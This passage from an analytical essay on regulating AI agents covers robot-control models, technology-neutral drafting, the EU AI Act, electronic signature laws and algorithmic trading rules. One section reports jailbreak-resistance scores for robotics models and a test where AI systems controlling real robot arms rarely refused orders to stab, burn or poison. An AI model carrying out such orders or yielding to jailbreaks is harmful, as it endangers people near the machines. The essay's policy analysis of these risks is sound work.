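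Language models have also improved quickly on real machines. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models rank first and second in an evaluation company's index of robot control, ahead of every system with an architecture designed for that purpose.

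Even so, much depends on the software between the model and the motors. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the model. The models tested couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns general commands into coordinated joint movements. When models directed each movement of a simulated robot arm themselves, the best completed 5.5% of the tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a pretrained policy, but most of that success came from the policy, which scored even higher without a supervisor.

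Speed is one reason for this. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next command. On a real robot, a faster controller has to handle balance and contact, and it could also enforce limits on speed and force.

Google DeepMind divided the work in a similar way when it tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the system as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), this model controlled the arms and hands of an Apollo 2 humanoid while another model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow.

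The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Google DeepMind reported success in 96% of these operations. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the trial took place on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, but that the company didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted. The result is good evidence that such robots have reached factories, but it isn't good evidence of how safely they work around people.

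These results make it hard to distinguish software agents from robots by looking at the model. The same general model can write software and control a humanoid, with a similar coding setup for both. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that agents may soon be able to operate any robot and any internet-connected device, although delays and unreliability still limit them. The machine is much easier to classify, because a humanoid is a robot regardless of what controls it.

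### Whether to regulate the machine, the effect or the model

A law that placed the main duties on the "controlling model" would first have to identify it. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, either of the two models could qualify. If the law instead covered every model that can control a robot, it would impose robot duties on general models that are mostly used for emails and spreadsheets.

Models' refusals have also been weak protection. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real robot arms and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those were from one model on one task.

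Developers can probably improve on this. EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind measured 82% resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 99.5% for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. But a model that refuses every malicious order can still misjudge where someone's hand is. A force limit in the arm's own controller restrains the arm whether the model has been jailbroken or has made a mistake, and the manufacturer can test it before sale without predicting which model a customer will connect.

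Limits on force and speed have a gap too, because a slow, gentle arm can still pour poison into a cup. Preventing that requires judging what the task means, which only the model or a person supervising it can do. A law could therefore require developers who offer models for use with robots to test how those models respond to dangerous orders. It could also require them to give the results to the manufacturer or the business installing the model, which could use them in its risk assessment.

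The main duties to prevent injury should still attach to the machine, where the EU has already put them. Commands to pumps, breakers and similar equipment need a separate rule triggered by their effects, because the danger is often far from the equipment. Neither rule requires a legal category for agents that use robotic control. The bakery's robot arm would need its force limit and emergency stop whether an agent, a fixed program or the baker was moving it.

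## How technology-neutral laws are drafted, and the case for and against them

A law is technology-neutral if it states a duty or an effect without naming the technical means. For example, a force limit on a robot arm is neutral about the controller if it applies regardless of what controls the arm. Many legislators treat this as the proper way to write any law about computers. The European Union built its 2002 telecoms rules on the idea, and the handbook its officials use when preparing legislation still recommends it. If the principle is sound, it is a strong reason to leave the action interface out of a law on agents. However, Reed (2007) noted in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that supporters of neutrality use the term in several senses, and questioned whether it achieves what legislators want from it.

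### Three meanings of neutrality

A law can be neutral in the sense that it regulates effects and leaves the means open. A cap on carbon emissions limits how much a factory may emit and lets the factory decide how to comply. An equivalent law for agents might make a developer liable when its agent pays the wrong account, however the agent makes the payment.

In another sense, a neutral law avoids favouring one technology over another. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, explain that this can mean treating technologies with the same function alike or, more ambitiously, letting customers rather than the state decide which technologies succeed. (The Brussels think tank CERRE published the paper, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.)

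Neutrality can also mean wording that still applies after the technology changes. This is useful because a legislature can't reopen a statute every six months, and AI changes a lot in that time.

A law can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a statute made every agent wait five seconds before each payment. The statute would name no interface, and it would barely slow an agent that clicks through a bank's pages. But an agent paying forty invoices by API would need more than three minutes for a job that used to take a second. By contrast, a swimming pool's ban on glass names a material but could still work well in fifty years, because glass changes slowly.

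### How drafters write neutral rules

One method is to define things by function. The EU's 2002 telecoms law defined a communications network, roughly, as any system for conveying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. According to Meyers and colleagues, that definition has covered many later technologies. The US Copyright Act covers works fixed by any method "now known or later developed".

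Some technology-neutral definitions look specific because they list particular technologies. Paul Ohm's article for Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010) gives the example of the main US anti-hacking statute, which defines a computer by listing electronic, magnetic, optical and electrochemical devices. Congress meant the list to cover everything, and a federal appeals court has read it to include mobile phones and iPods.

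Drafters can also set a required result in the statute and leave the details to regulators or standards bodies, which can revise them faster. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to comply in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so its requirements become stricter as engineering improves. Many electronic signature laws use a method called functional equivalence, in which drafters identify the purpose an older form served and accept any technology that serves it.

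Definitions based on function can still rest on technical assumptions. The 2002 telecoms law defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals, which described a telephone company well. Many internet calling and messaging services ran over a connection the customer had bought from someone else, so they escaped telephone companies' duties even when they did the same job. Meyers and colleagues describe years of complaints about unfair competition before the EU rewrote the definition in 2018. Similarly, a law on agents that "submit payment instructions to a bank" sounds functional but might miss an agent that writes a payment file for other software to upload.

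### Precise rules and general standards

Critics often object that neutral laws are vague. But vagueness and neutrality are separate choices, as four possible rules for the bakery's agent show.

| | Precise rule | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interface left out | The owner must confirm any payment over €1,000 | The developer must take reasonable care to prevent mistaken payments |
| Interface named | The owner must confirm any payment over €1,000 that an agent makes by screen control | The developer of a screen-controlling agent must take reasonable care to prevent mistaken payments |

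Louis Kaplow, an American lawyer and economist, compared precise rules with general standards in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A precise rule takes a lot of work to write, because the legislator has to work out in advance what to forbid. A general standard takes less work to write but more to use, because people subject to it have to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. It therefore makes sense to write a precise rule for situations that come up often in much the same form, and to leave rare and varied ones to a standard.

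Agents' payments are frequent and similar, so Kaplow's argument favours a precise rule for them, but not necessarily one that names the interface. The bank always knows the amount of a payment, but it may not know whether the owner or an agent clicked the button. Naming the interface would improve the rule only if the interface predicted mistaken payments well enough to justify the trouble of finding out which one the agent used.

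General standards are particularly hard on small firms. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) point out in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that a company can easily follow a law that requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will produce a required result. Some neutral regulations address this by listing examples of acceptable technologies without excluding others. For example, a law could require an effective limit on an agent's spending and list an API token with a spending cap as one acceptable method. A small developer could use the token without paying for legal advice, while a larger firm could try to show that its limit on a screen-controlling agent works equally well.

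### Whether neutral wording keeps up with technology

The more abstract a law is, the longer it is likely to last, but the less certain people can be about what it allows today. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this trade-off as the central problem. He argues that laws should avoid referring to specific technologies as far as this helps the laws last and still leaves them certain enough. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is to interpret the text. He suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically.

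The speed of change is a strong argument for keeping agents' interfaces out of the statute itself. In 2026, the ranking of coding, screen control and tool calling by vulnerability to planted instructions changed within months. A regulator could revise guidance that quickly, but a parliament would struggle to amend a statute in the same time.

Neutral wording has limits even when technology changes quickly. In 2007 Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, identified several problems that technical change causes for law. It may create a need for entirely new rules, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make the old rule cover too much or too little, or make it obsolete. Neutral wording helps most with obsolescence and with rules that cover too little. It can make uncertainty worse, because it is harder to tell what a broad phrase includes, and it doesn't help when an entirely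 new rule is needed and nobody has thought to write one.

American copyright law has long had such difficulties. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that Congress could not have known whether applying the 1976 Copyright Act to later inventions would serve the Act's goals. Extending copyright to a new device may do much more harm than applying it to the old device it resembles. He also thinks that broad wording leads legislators to believe they needn't update the law, so its scope becomes less certain as it ages.

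Aereo, a company that sent broadcast television to its customers over the internet, tested one of those boundaries. Copyright law required cable companies to pay for retransmitting programmes because retransmission counted as a public performance. Aereo gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and argued that it was making many private transmissions. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it. The majority found that what customers received was much like cable. Justice Scalia, dissenting, considered how the equipment worked and concluded that the subscribers, not Aereo, were transmitting the programmes.

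The Act's neutral wording did not specify which approach the judges should take. A law on anyone who "initiates a payment" could divide a court in the same way. A judge who looked at the result might conclude that the agent's developer initiated the bakery's payment, while one who looked at the mechanism might conclude that the owner did, because the agent used the owner's browser and login.

Greenberg proposes listing the technologies that copyright covers, along with anything substantially equivalent. An agency would decide what counts as equivalent. Most new technologies that didn't fit the list could still use copyrighted works in return for a compulsory fee.

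*Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) accepts much of Greenberg's diagnosis but doubts that naming specific technologies would solve the problem. A park's ban on skateboards is clearer than a ban on vehicles, but it becomes unclear when someone arrives on a hoverboard. Every item on a list of technologies has unclear limits, and a court deciding whether two devices are equivalent still has to choose between comparing how they work and comparing the results they produce. Linford adds that the technology-specific clauses already in copyright law, which industries lobbied for, are often hard to understand and of little help with later inventions.

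Greenberg also argues that neutrality is partly a pretence, because applying old law to new technology tends to protect established businesses. Linford replies that Congress chose to protect copyright owners against new kinds of copying, and that a law can apply equally to every technology without being neutral about values.

Linford has the better argument about lists, at least for agents. If a law listed four interface categories, courts would have to settle disputes over the boundaries between them, and legislators would still have to specify whether results or mechanisms matter. Legislators can specify that directly in a neutral law, although Greenberg warns that some disagreement would remain.

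### Surveillance laws that expire with their technology

Ohm presents three arguments for neutral laws: they treat similar technologies consistently, they keep up with change, and they spare legislators from making decisions about technology they don't understand. He rejects all three as reasons for making neutrality the default in surveillance law.

His main example closely resembles a law based on interfaces. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it much harder for intelligence agencies to collect a foreigner's communications from a cable than from a satellite link. By the mid-2000s most international calls travelled by cable. Officials told Congress that it made no sense for the rules to depend on how a call travelled, and in 2008 Congress dropped the distinction for foreign targets abroad.

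Ohm agrees that the law should treat similar technologies alike, but says that legislators first have to find out whether the technologies are similar. A general principle of neutrality adds nothing to that comparison and can discourage legislators from making it. In this case, other witnesses disputed the government's account of 1978, saying that cables already carried many international calls, so Congress might have had a good reason to treat the two differently. Similarly, if reliable tests showed that screen control caused agents to make more mistaken payments under equal conditions, a principle of neutrality would be a poor reason to ignore that result.

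Ohm objects that laws that keep up with change can expand further than anyone considered. A 1994 statute required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could wiretap with lawful authority. Congress had studied digital telephone exchanges, but it wrote the law in general terms, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and some internet calls. Supporters of neutrality can reply that the police have the same reasons to intercept a call whichever network carries it. Ohm is concerned that Congress had heard little evidence about the costs of building surveillance into the internet.

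Ohm argues that a neutral surveillance law usually hands decisions about new technology to the executive, the branch the law is supposed to restrain. A law that names a technology stops applying when people move to another one. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and considers it an advantage, because it forces the government to return to Congress for new powers.

He concedes that such laws need neutral rules behind them, or nothing would protect people in the gaps between statutes. In the United States, the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches covers those gaps. Courts once applied even that ban differently depending on the surveillance technique. Investigators needed a warrant to push a microphone into a wall on a spike, but not to press one against the wall, and one appeals court objected to measuring rights in "fractions of inches". Since 1967 the Supreme Court has instead asked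 whether surveillance invades a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Recent experience gives little reason to expect Congress to update a law when technology changes. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) observes that parts of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 are decades out of date. For example, *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the Act lets a defendant ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawfully intercepted phone call but doesn't offer the same remedy for an email. Cooper wants Congress to remove this and other differences and make the framework more neutral. The Act is also an awkward example for supporters of neutrality because, as Brookings notes, its drafters meant it to accommodate new technology.

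Whether a technology sunset works probably depends on who loses when the law no longer covers the technology in use. In the dispute over cables, the government wanted more power, and it pressed Congress until it got a new law. If a duty applied only to agents that control screens, and if developers then moved their agents to APIs, the developers would escape the duty and have no reason to ask for a new one. The users the duty had protected would have to persuade the legislature themselves. Ohm's argument is therefore much stronger for laws that give powers to governments than for laws that impose duties on companies.

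### The AI Act's definition and its treatment of agents

The EU's AI Act combines neutral and technology-specific drafting. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". The definition covers both a system that moves a robot arm and one that fills in a web form, so changing an agent's action interface doesn't affect whether it counts as an AI system.

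It covers systems that only give a person recommendations to read and take no action themselves, so it is much broader than the definition in California's SB 1106.

Article 3(1) is also neutral among AI techniques, though not between AI and other software. Systems that learn from labelled examples, from trial and error or from rules of logic can all qualify. But the word "infers" excludes programs that only follow instructions people wrote. If a fixed script and an AI agent both pay the wrong mill, the Act can apply only to the agent.

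The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and says that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models already cover them. Developers therefore have to ensure that their agents don't use prohibited forms of manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and leaves open the possibility of further measures.

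Meyers and colleagues agree that an agent is an AI system but think it fits the Act badly. The high-risk rules depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, but an agent may move between purposes. The bakery's agent could pay the mill in the morning, which isn't a high-risk use, and rank job applicants in the afternoon, which generally is. A developer might therefore apply the high-risk rules to everything the agent does, even where the Act doesn't require it. The Act also places most duties on the company that provides a system, although much of an agent's risk comes from the business that sets its goals and permissions.

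Interface categories wouldn't solve either problem. The bakery's agent might use the same mouse and keyboard to pay the mill and rank the applicants, and its owner would choose its permissions whichever interface it used.

### General-purpose models and the risk of lock-in

The Commission's 2021 proposal was more neutral than the final Act. It regulated AI systems according to their uses and had no special rules for general-purpose models, the trained components that developers can build into many products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added separate rules for these models. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI and that special duties for some models would depart from technological neutrality.

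The final Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

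There is a good case that this departure from neutrality made the Act more future-proof. A law based on intended uses would have barely covered a model with thousands of possible uses, and would have been out of date almost as soon as it took effect. The special regime widened the Act's coverage and left the general definition of an AI system in place. On this view, naming a technology does harm when it narrows a law, but can help when it covers something the general rules miss.

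Meyers and colleagues worry instead that the Act will lock in the technology and business arrangements of the early 2020s. They argue that it could have kept responsibility with the companies that build models into systems, although they acknowledge that those companies and the model developers were already blaming each other for the risks. They mainly object to using computing power as a proxy for risk, because they think it is a poor proxy and may become a worse one. For example, a large model can be used to train a smaller one that performs almost as well, and the smaller model may inherit dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat the smaller model as part of the original only if the same company made both. The proxy also encourages companies and regulators to spend time counting operations instead of studying what a model can do.

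These two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, a definition that Meyers and colleagues themselves regard as largely neutral. The argument that the Act will last rests mainly on its decision to cover such models, while the worry about lock-in applies mainly to the computing-power threshold used to sort them. The Commission can change that threshold without a new statute, which reduces the risk of lock-in but doesn't make computing power a better measure.

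Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, number of users, input and output modalities (such as text or images), level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The Act therefore combines a precise threshold with a more open assessment, much as Koops recommended.

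A model's modalities are the forms of its inputs and outputs, and they don't determine its action interface. A model that reads screenshots and produces text could use that text to click a button, call an API or direct a robot. Access to tools is much closer to an action interface. The Act treats that access as evidence of risk but doesn't set different duties for each kind of tool.

However, a designation imposes duties on the model's provider, which often doesn't choose how an agent acts. If another company built the bakery's agent on a designated model and gave it the owner's bank login instead of a token with a spending limit, Annex XIII would add nothing to that company's duties.

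## Electronic signatures: naming a technology against naming a function

Between 1995 and 2001, legislators wrote some electronic signature laws that named a technology and others that named what a signature is for. Both kinds were meant to remove doubt about whether an email satisfied the thousands of older laws that required documents to be "in writing" or "signed". A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found more than 2,500 US state laws just on keeping cancelled cheques.

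One contract can show how the designs differ. Suppose the mill offers to sell the bakery 100 sacks of flour a month for a year, in a place where such a contract needs a signed document. The bakery's owner accepts by email and types her name at the bottom. Two months later flour gets cheaper, and she denies having signed anything.

### Utah and Germany write a technology into law

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first comprehensive law of its kind, was built around public-key cryptography, in which each person has a private key and a matching public key that anyone can look up. To sign a contract, the signer's software turns the text into a short string that would change if anyone altered a word, then encrypts the string with the signer's private key. The recipient's software decrypts the string with the signer's public key, computes the string again from the contract it received,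 and compares the two. If they match, someone with the signer's private key signed exactly this text.

The match doesn't prove who that person was, because a forger could publish a key under the owner's name. Utah therefore relied on certification authorities, which check a customer's identity and issue a certificate linking her to a public key. The state licensed these authorities and made most of them post a financial guarantee (Biddle, *Misplaced Priorities*, 1996). Licensed authorities also needed an annual audit by an accredited computer security professional or a certified accountant with expertise in the field. An authority could operate without a licence, but then its customers' signatures didn't get the Act's legal advantages.

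If the bakery's owner had signed with a certified key, her signature would have satisfied the law as long as it matched a valid certificate from a licensed authority, she intended to sign, and the mill didn't know of a problem such as a stolen key. Once the signature matched the certificate, a court would have presumed that all these conditions were met. The owner would then have needed evidence that someone else had used her key. Biddle thought this exposed consumers to far more risk than they faced with a credit card, while a licensed authority could limit its liability to an amount stated in the certificate.

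The Act didn't cover the name typed in the email, but it didn't invalidate other kinds of signature. A court would therefore have applied older law and asked whether the owner typed her name intending to authenticate the message.

Germany's law of 1997 also defined a digital signature by its keys. Kuner (1996), in *German Draft Digital Signature Law (SigG)*, called it the first such law in Europe and noted that it dealt mainly with technical requirements. Certification authorities needed a licence before opening. The law allowed other kinds of signature unless another statute required a digital one. But Kuner warned in *German Digital Signature Law (SigG)* that the government openly wanted its "voluntary" scheme to become the de facto standard.

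The German law left the legal effect of a digital signature to later legislation. Even if a German court in 1998 had excellent reasons to believe that a key's owner had signed with it, no rule allowed that signature to replace one in ink.

### What became of the two laws

No certification authority had qualified under Utah's Act by November 1995. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) no longer required a state agency to act as a certification authority, but still allowed it to. Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, wrote that the law was "not being used" and that its repeal was no bad thing. Windley, a former chief information officer of the state, still liked the technology and suggested that Utah issue a digital signature with every driving licence. The legislature repealed the Act in 2006.

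The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons for the repeal: new state and federal laws in 2000 had adopted technological neutrality, and public-key signatures had not caught on in Utah. The second reason doesn't show that naming a technology was the mistake. Online commerce was small in the 1990s, and certified keys were inconvenient for everyday purchases such as books. The customer had to prove her identity to an authority and guard her key, and the seller needed software to check it, while most shoppers could just type in a card number.

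Biddle (1997) offered a different explanation in *Legislating Market Winners*, arguing that laws like Utah's protected a business model that the market wouldn't have produced by itself. The later history of the technology fits this argument. Public-key certificates now secure connections to almost every website. Browsers and servers check them without any effort from the user, whereas few people wanted to manage keys to sign contracts.

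Germany replaced its law in 2001 to comply with an EU directive. Strothmann reported for the Institute of European Media Law that certification authorities could now operate without official authorisation. The new law kept certificates and added "qualified" signatures, which German civil law began to accept in place of handwritten ones. The more flexible law doesn't seem to have been enough to make electronic signing popular. Adobe's *Electronic Signature Laws & Regulations* describes electronic signatures as not commonly used in Germany, although Adobe sells signing software and gives no figures.

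Utah's experience is therefore fairly good evidence that a statute can't create demand for a technology, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if the technology had been cheap and easy to use.

### Asking what a signature is for

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can adopt. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce applied functional equivalence to writing and signatures. A written document lets people consult its terms later, so an electronic record counts as writing if it remains accessible for later use. A signature identifies a person and shows that they approve of the contents.

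Under the 1996 law, a court considering the flour contract would ask whether the typed name identified the owner and showed her approval. It would also ask whether the method was as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose, in light of all the circumstances. An email might be reliable enough between a bakery and a mill that have dealt with each other for years. The court might expect something stronger if the owner were selling the bakery to a stranger.

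This test gives courts flexibility but makes it harder for businesses to know in advance whether a signature will be valid. To reduce this uncertainty, UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures lists features that make a method reliable. For example, only the signer should control the data used to make the signature, and any later change to the signature should be detectable. Public-key signatures have these features, but the law also lets people prove that another method is reliable.

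The reliability test also let a party who had undoubtedly signed try to escape the contract by arguing that the signature method was too weak. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention therefore accepted any method that had in fact identified the signer and shown the signer's approval, even if the method seemed unreliable in general.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA; National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model for American state laws, has no reliability test for signatures. Under the act, an electronic signature is any sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record, or logically associates with it, and adopts with the intent to sign. A click on "I agree" or a voice on an answering machine can qualify, but using a private key only to log in to a system does not. The act treats security procedures as evidence of who signed but gives them no special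 legal presumption.

An American court applying UETA would first check whether the bakery and the mill had agreed to deal electronically, which their emails would probably show. It would then decide whether the owner sent the message and meant her name as a signature. If the email left out the quantity of flour, the contract could still be unenforceable, because UETA doesn't remove the other requirements for a paper contract.

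Congress passed a similar federal law, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN), in 2000. A state can replace ESIGN's basic rule by enacting the standard text of UETA or by setting its own procedures, but those procedures can't require a specific technology or give it greater legal status. States are exempt from this limit when they make their own purchases. Utah's presumptions in favour of certified keys were the kind of advantage Congress wanted to prevent.

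The technology writer Udell (2002) recalled in *Utah's PKI experiment* that he was at first dismayed by ESIGN's lack of guidance on keys or certification authorities, then accepted the case for leaving them out, and then changed his mind repeatedly.

Neutral laws have spread much further than Utah's did. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA. UNCITRAL (2025) reports that more than 90 countries had enacted its 1996 model law by 2024, when it adopted a newer one. These figures show that legislatures liked the design, but not that it caused people to sign more contracts online, because faster internet connections and better software arrived in the same years. Countries also had a reason to copy a text that their trading partners already used.

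### The EU's two levels of protection

The EU combines a neutral rule with special status for one kind of signature. Article 25 of its 2014 electronic identification regulation, eIDAS, bars courts from denying a signature legal effect, or refusing to consider it as evidence, solely because it is electronic or isn't "qualified". The same article gives a qualified signature the legal effect of a handwritten one. A 2024 amendment kept both rules.

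To make a qualified signature, a person needs a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved signing device, which may be a remote service. In practice, providers use public-key cryptography, though the regulation's definition doesn't name it.

The effect of the name typed in the email depends on national law. A court can't reject the name just because it is electronic, but eIDAS lets countries decide which contracts need a particular form. Where a German statute requires written form and allows an electronic substitute, the civil code generally requires a qualified signature. In that case, a German court could accept the email as evidence that the owner agreed to buy the flour and still find the contract invalid. If she had used a qualified signature, the court would only need to check that it was valid. She could still argue that the mill had deceived her, as she could with an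 ink signature.

The upper level of the EU's electronic signature rules resembles Utah's Act more than their reputation for neutrality suggests. Both rely on certificates and official oversight, and both reward the people who use them. The main difference is that the EU also protects simpler signatures, while Utah's Act left them to other law. An American state probably couldn't copy the EU's upper level for private contracts, because ESIGN bars states from giving a specific technology greater legal status.

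The 2024 amendment may also produce better evidence about why people avoid qualified signatures. It requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and people must be able to make qualified signatures with it for free, at least for private purposes. If use then rises sharply, cost and inconvenience were probably important obstacles.

### Contracts made by programs

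These laws also had to settle what happens when a computer accepts a contract that no person has looked at. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond "without review or action by an individual". The official comments give two examples. In one, a customer orders books through a shop's website. In the other, a car maker's computer detects that stocks are low and sends a structured order to a supplier's computer, much as an AI agent might now use an API.

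Both examples fall under the same rules. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knows about it, and the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used them. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws described such a program as a tool and made its user responsible for the results. It also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

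A flour order placed by the bakery's agent is therefore the bakery's own act, whether the agent calls the mill's API, clicks through the mill's online shop or writes a program that sends the order. UETA would cover the order but not the payment, because it leaves bank transfers to other laws. ESIGN also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A state that enforced contracts agents made by API but not those they made by screen control would probably conflict with ESIGN's limit on favouring a technology.

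UETA does treat people and programs differently when they make errors. Suppose the owner types 1,000 sacks instead of 100 on the mill's website. She can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she notifies the mill promptly, she follows reasonable instructions for returning the flour, and she hasn't benefited from it. The rule encourages sellers to add a confirmation page. It covers only errors by individuals, so it doesn't apply if the bakery's agent makes the same mistake. The bakery then has to rely on its contract with the mill or on the general law of mistake, unless the two businesses had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the mill failed to follow it.

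UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting deals more directly with unpredictable systems. It covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, even if the same input does not always produce the same output. The law's guide mentions structured messages between computers, bots that scrape websites and "smart contracts" written in code, and gives the example of a device opening a valve to deliver something through a pipeline. All four action interfaces can therefore fall within the law when a business uses them to make or perform a contract.

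The law attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The bakery couldn't avoid responsibility for an order by pointing out that nobody there knew what the model would do.

Under an optional article, the mill couldn't rely on an order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery didn't expect it. If the agent ordered 10,000 sacks instead of the usual 100, the mill would struggle to show that it noticed nothing strange. If the agent ordered 130, the bakery would probably have to pay. UNCITRAL acknowledges that this article is "medium-specific" because it applies only to automated contracting. The article is still neutral about interfaces, since its test depends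 on what each side could expect, not on whether the agent clicked a button or called an API.

The 2024 law also abandons functional equivalence. According to the guide, automated contracting doesn't always have a clear equivalent on paper, so drafters may have no older form whose purpose they can identify and preserve. The law is a template with no force until a country enacts it.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

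The rules on attribution apply well to AI agents. A law can make the bakery answerable for its agent's orders without classifying the agent's interface, and American states have had such a rule for more than two decades. Interface categories would give the bakery and the mill something else to dispute without helping to settle the main issue, which is whose agent it was.

Part of the EU's design could also carry over to agents. A law could accept any reasonable evidence that an agent had its user's authority, and give a stronger presumption to a method that identifies the agent and records the limits on its permission. A bank token with a spending cap might qualify. Utah's experience suggests that the favoured method has to be convenient enough for people to use, and that the law shouldn't leave users with most of the losses when someone steals their credentials.

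Existing qualified signatures wouldn't easily provide such a method. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can sign, and that person must have sole control of the data used for signing. If the owner gave her agent the means to use her signature, it's doubtful that she would still have that control. A company can instead use an electronic seal, which its server can apply automatically. A qualified seal creates a presumption that a document came from the company and hasn't been altered, but eIDAS doesn't equate it with a handwritten signature.

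The comparison is much weaker for rules meant to prevent accidents. Signature laws help a court decide whether someone agreed to a contract, usually after a dispute has begun. A typed name and an ink signature can prove the same agreement, so there is little reason to treat them differently. But a screen and an API can offer very different chances to stop a mistaken order, even when the order binds the bakery equally. A law can therefore treat the two alike as proof of agreement and still set different rules for preventing mistakes. UNCITRAL's guide allows other laws to impose special requirements on automated systems.

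Contract law also deals mainly with people who chose to do business with each other. UETA applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, and the 2024 model law lets the parties decide how to divide many of the risks. A person injured by a robot arm, or a hospital that loses its water because an agent closed the wrong valve, made no such agreement.

A valid signature can authenticate a bad order. If the bakery's agent uses a valid key to sign an order to the mill for 1,000 sacks, the signature shows that nobody changed the number on the way. To stop the order, the bakery would have needed a purchase limit or a person who checked the quantity before the agent sent it.

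## Automated trading: rules for the algorithm and rules for the access channel

Financial regulators have for more than a decade required brokers and exchanges to use limits that stop a mistaken order before it goes out. An order for a thousand times too many shares can move the price for everyone trading that day, so regulators had more reason to step in than they would over the bakery's order for ten times too much flour, which hurts two businesses.

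Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm's duties depend on whether software chose the terms of an order, how fast the firm sends messages to an exchange, and whose connection carries the order. American regulators have relied mostly on the connection.

### Decisions, speed and connections

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether and when to place it, its price and its quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Software that only forwards orders to an exchange doesn't count.

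ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, interprets the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. Trading qualifies if an algorithm determines even one order parameter. Having a trader approve every order doesn't change this, because the algorithm has still determined the parameter. But a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that software doesn't handle the execution either. The definition applies however the algorithm submits orders, whether by clicking on a trading screen or through an API.

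A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, describes a system with limited human intervention as one that makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". ESMA counts strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading, so it would probably disagree with a firm that argued a language model has no such parameters because it can respond differently to the same prompt.

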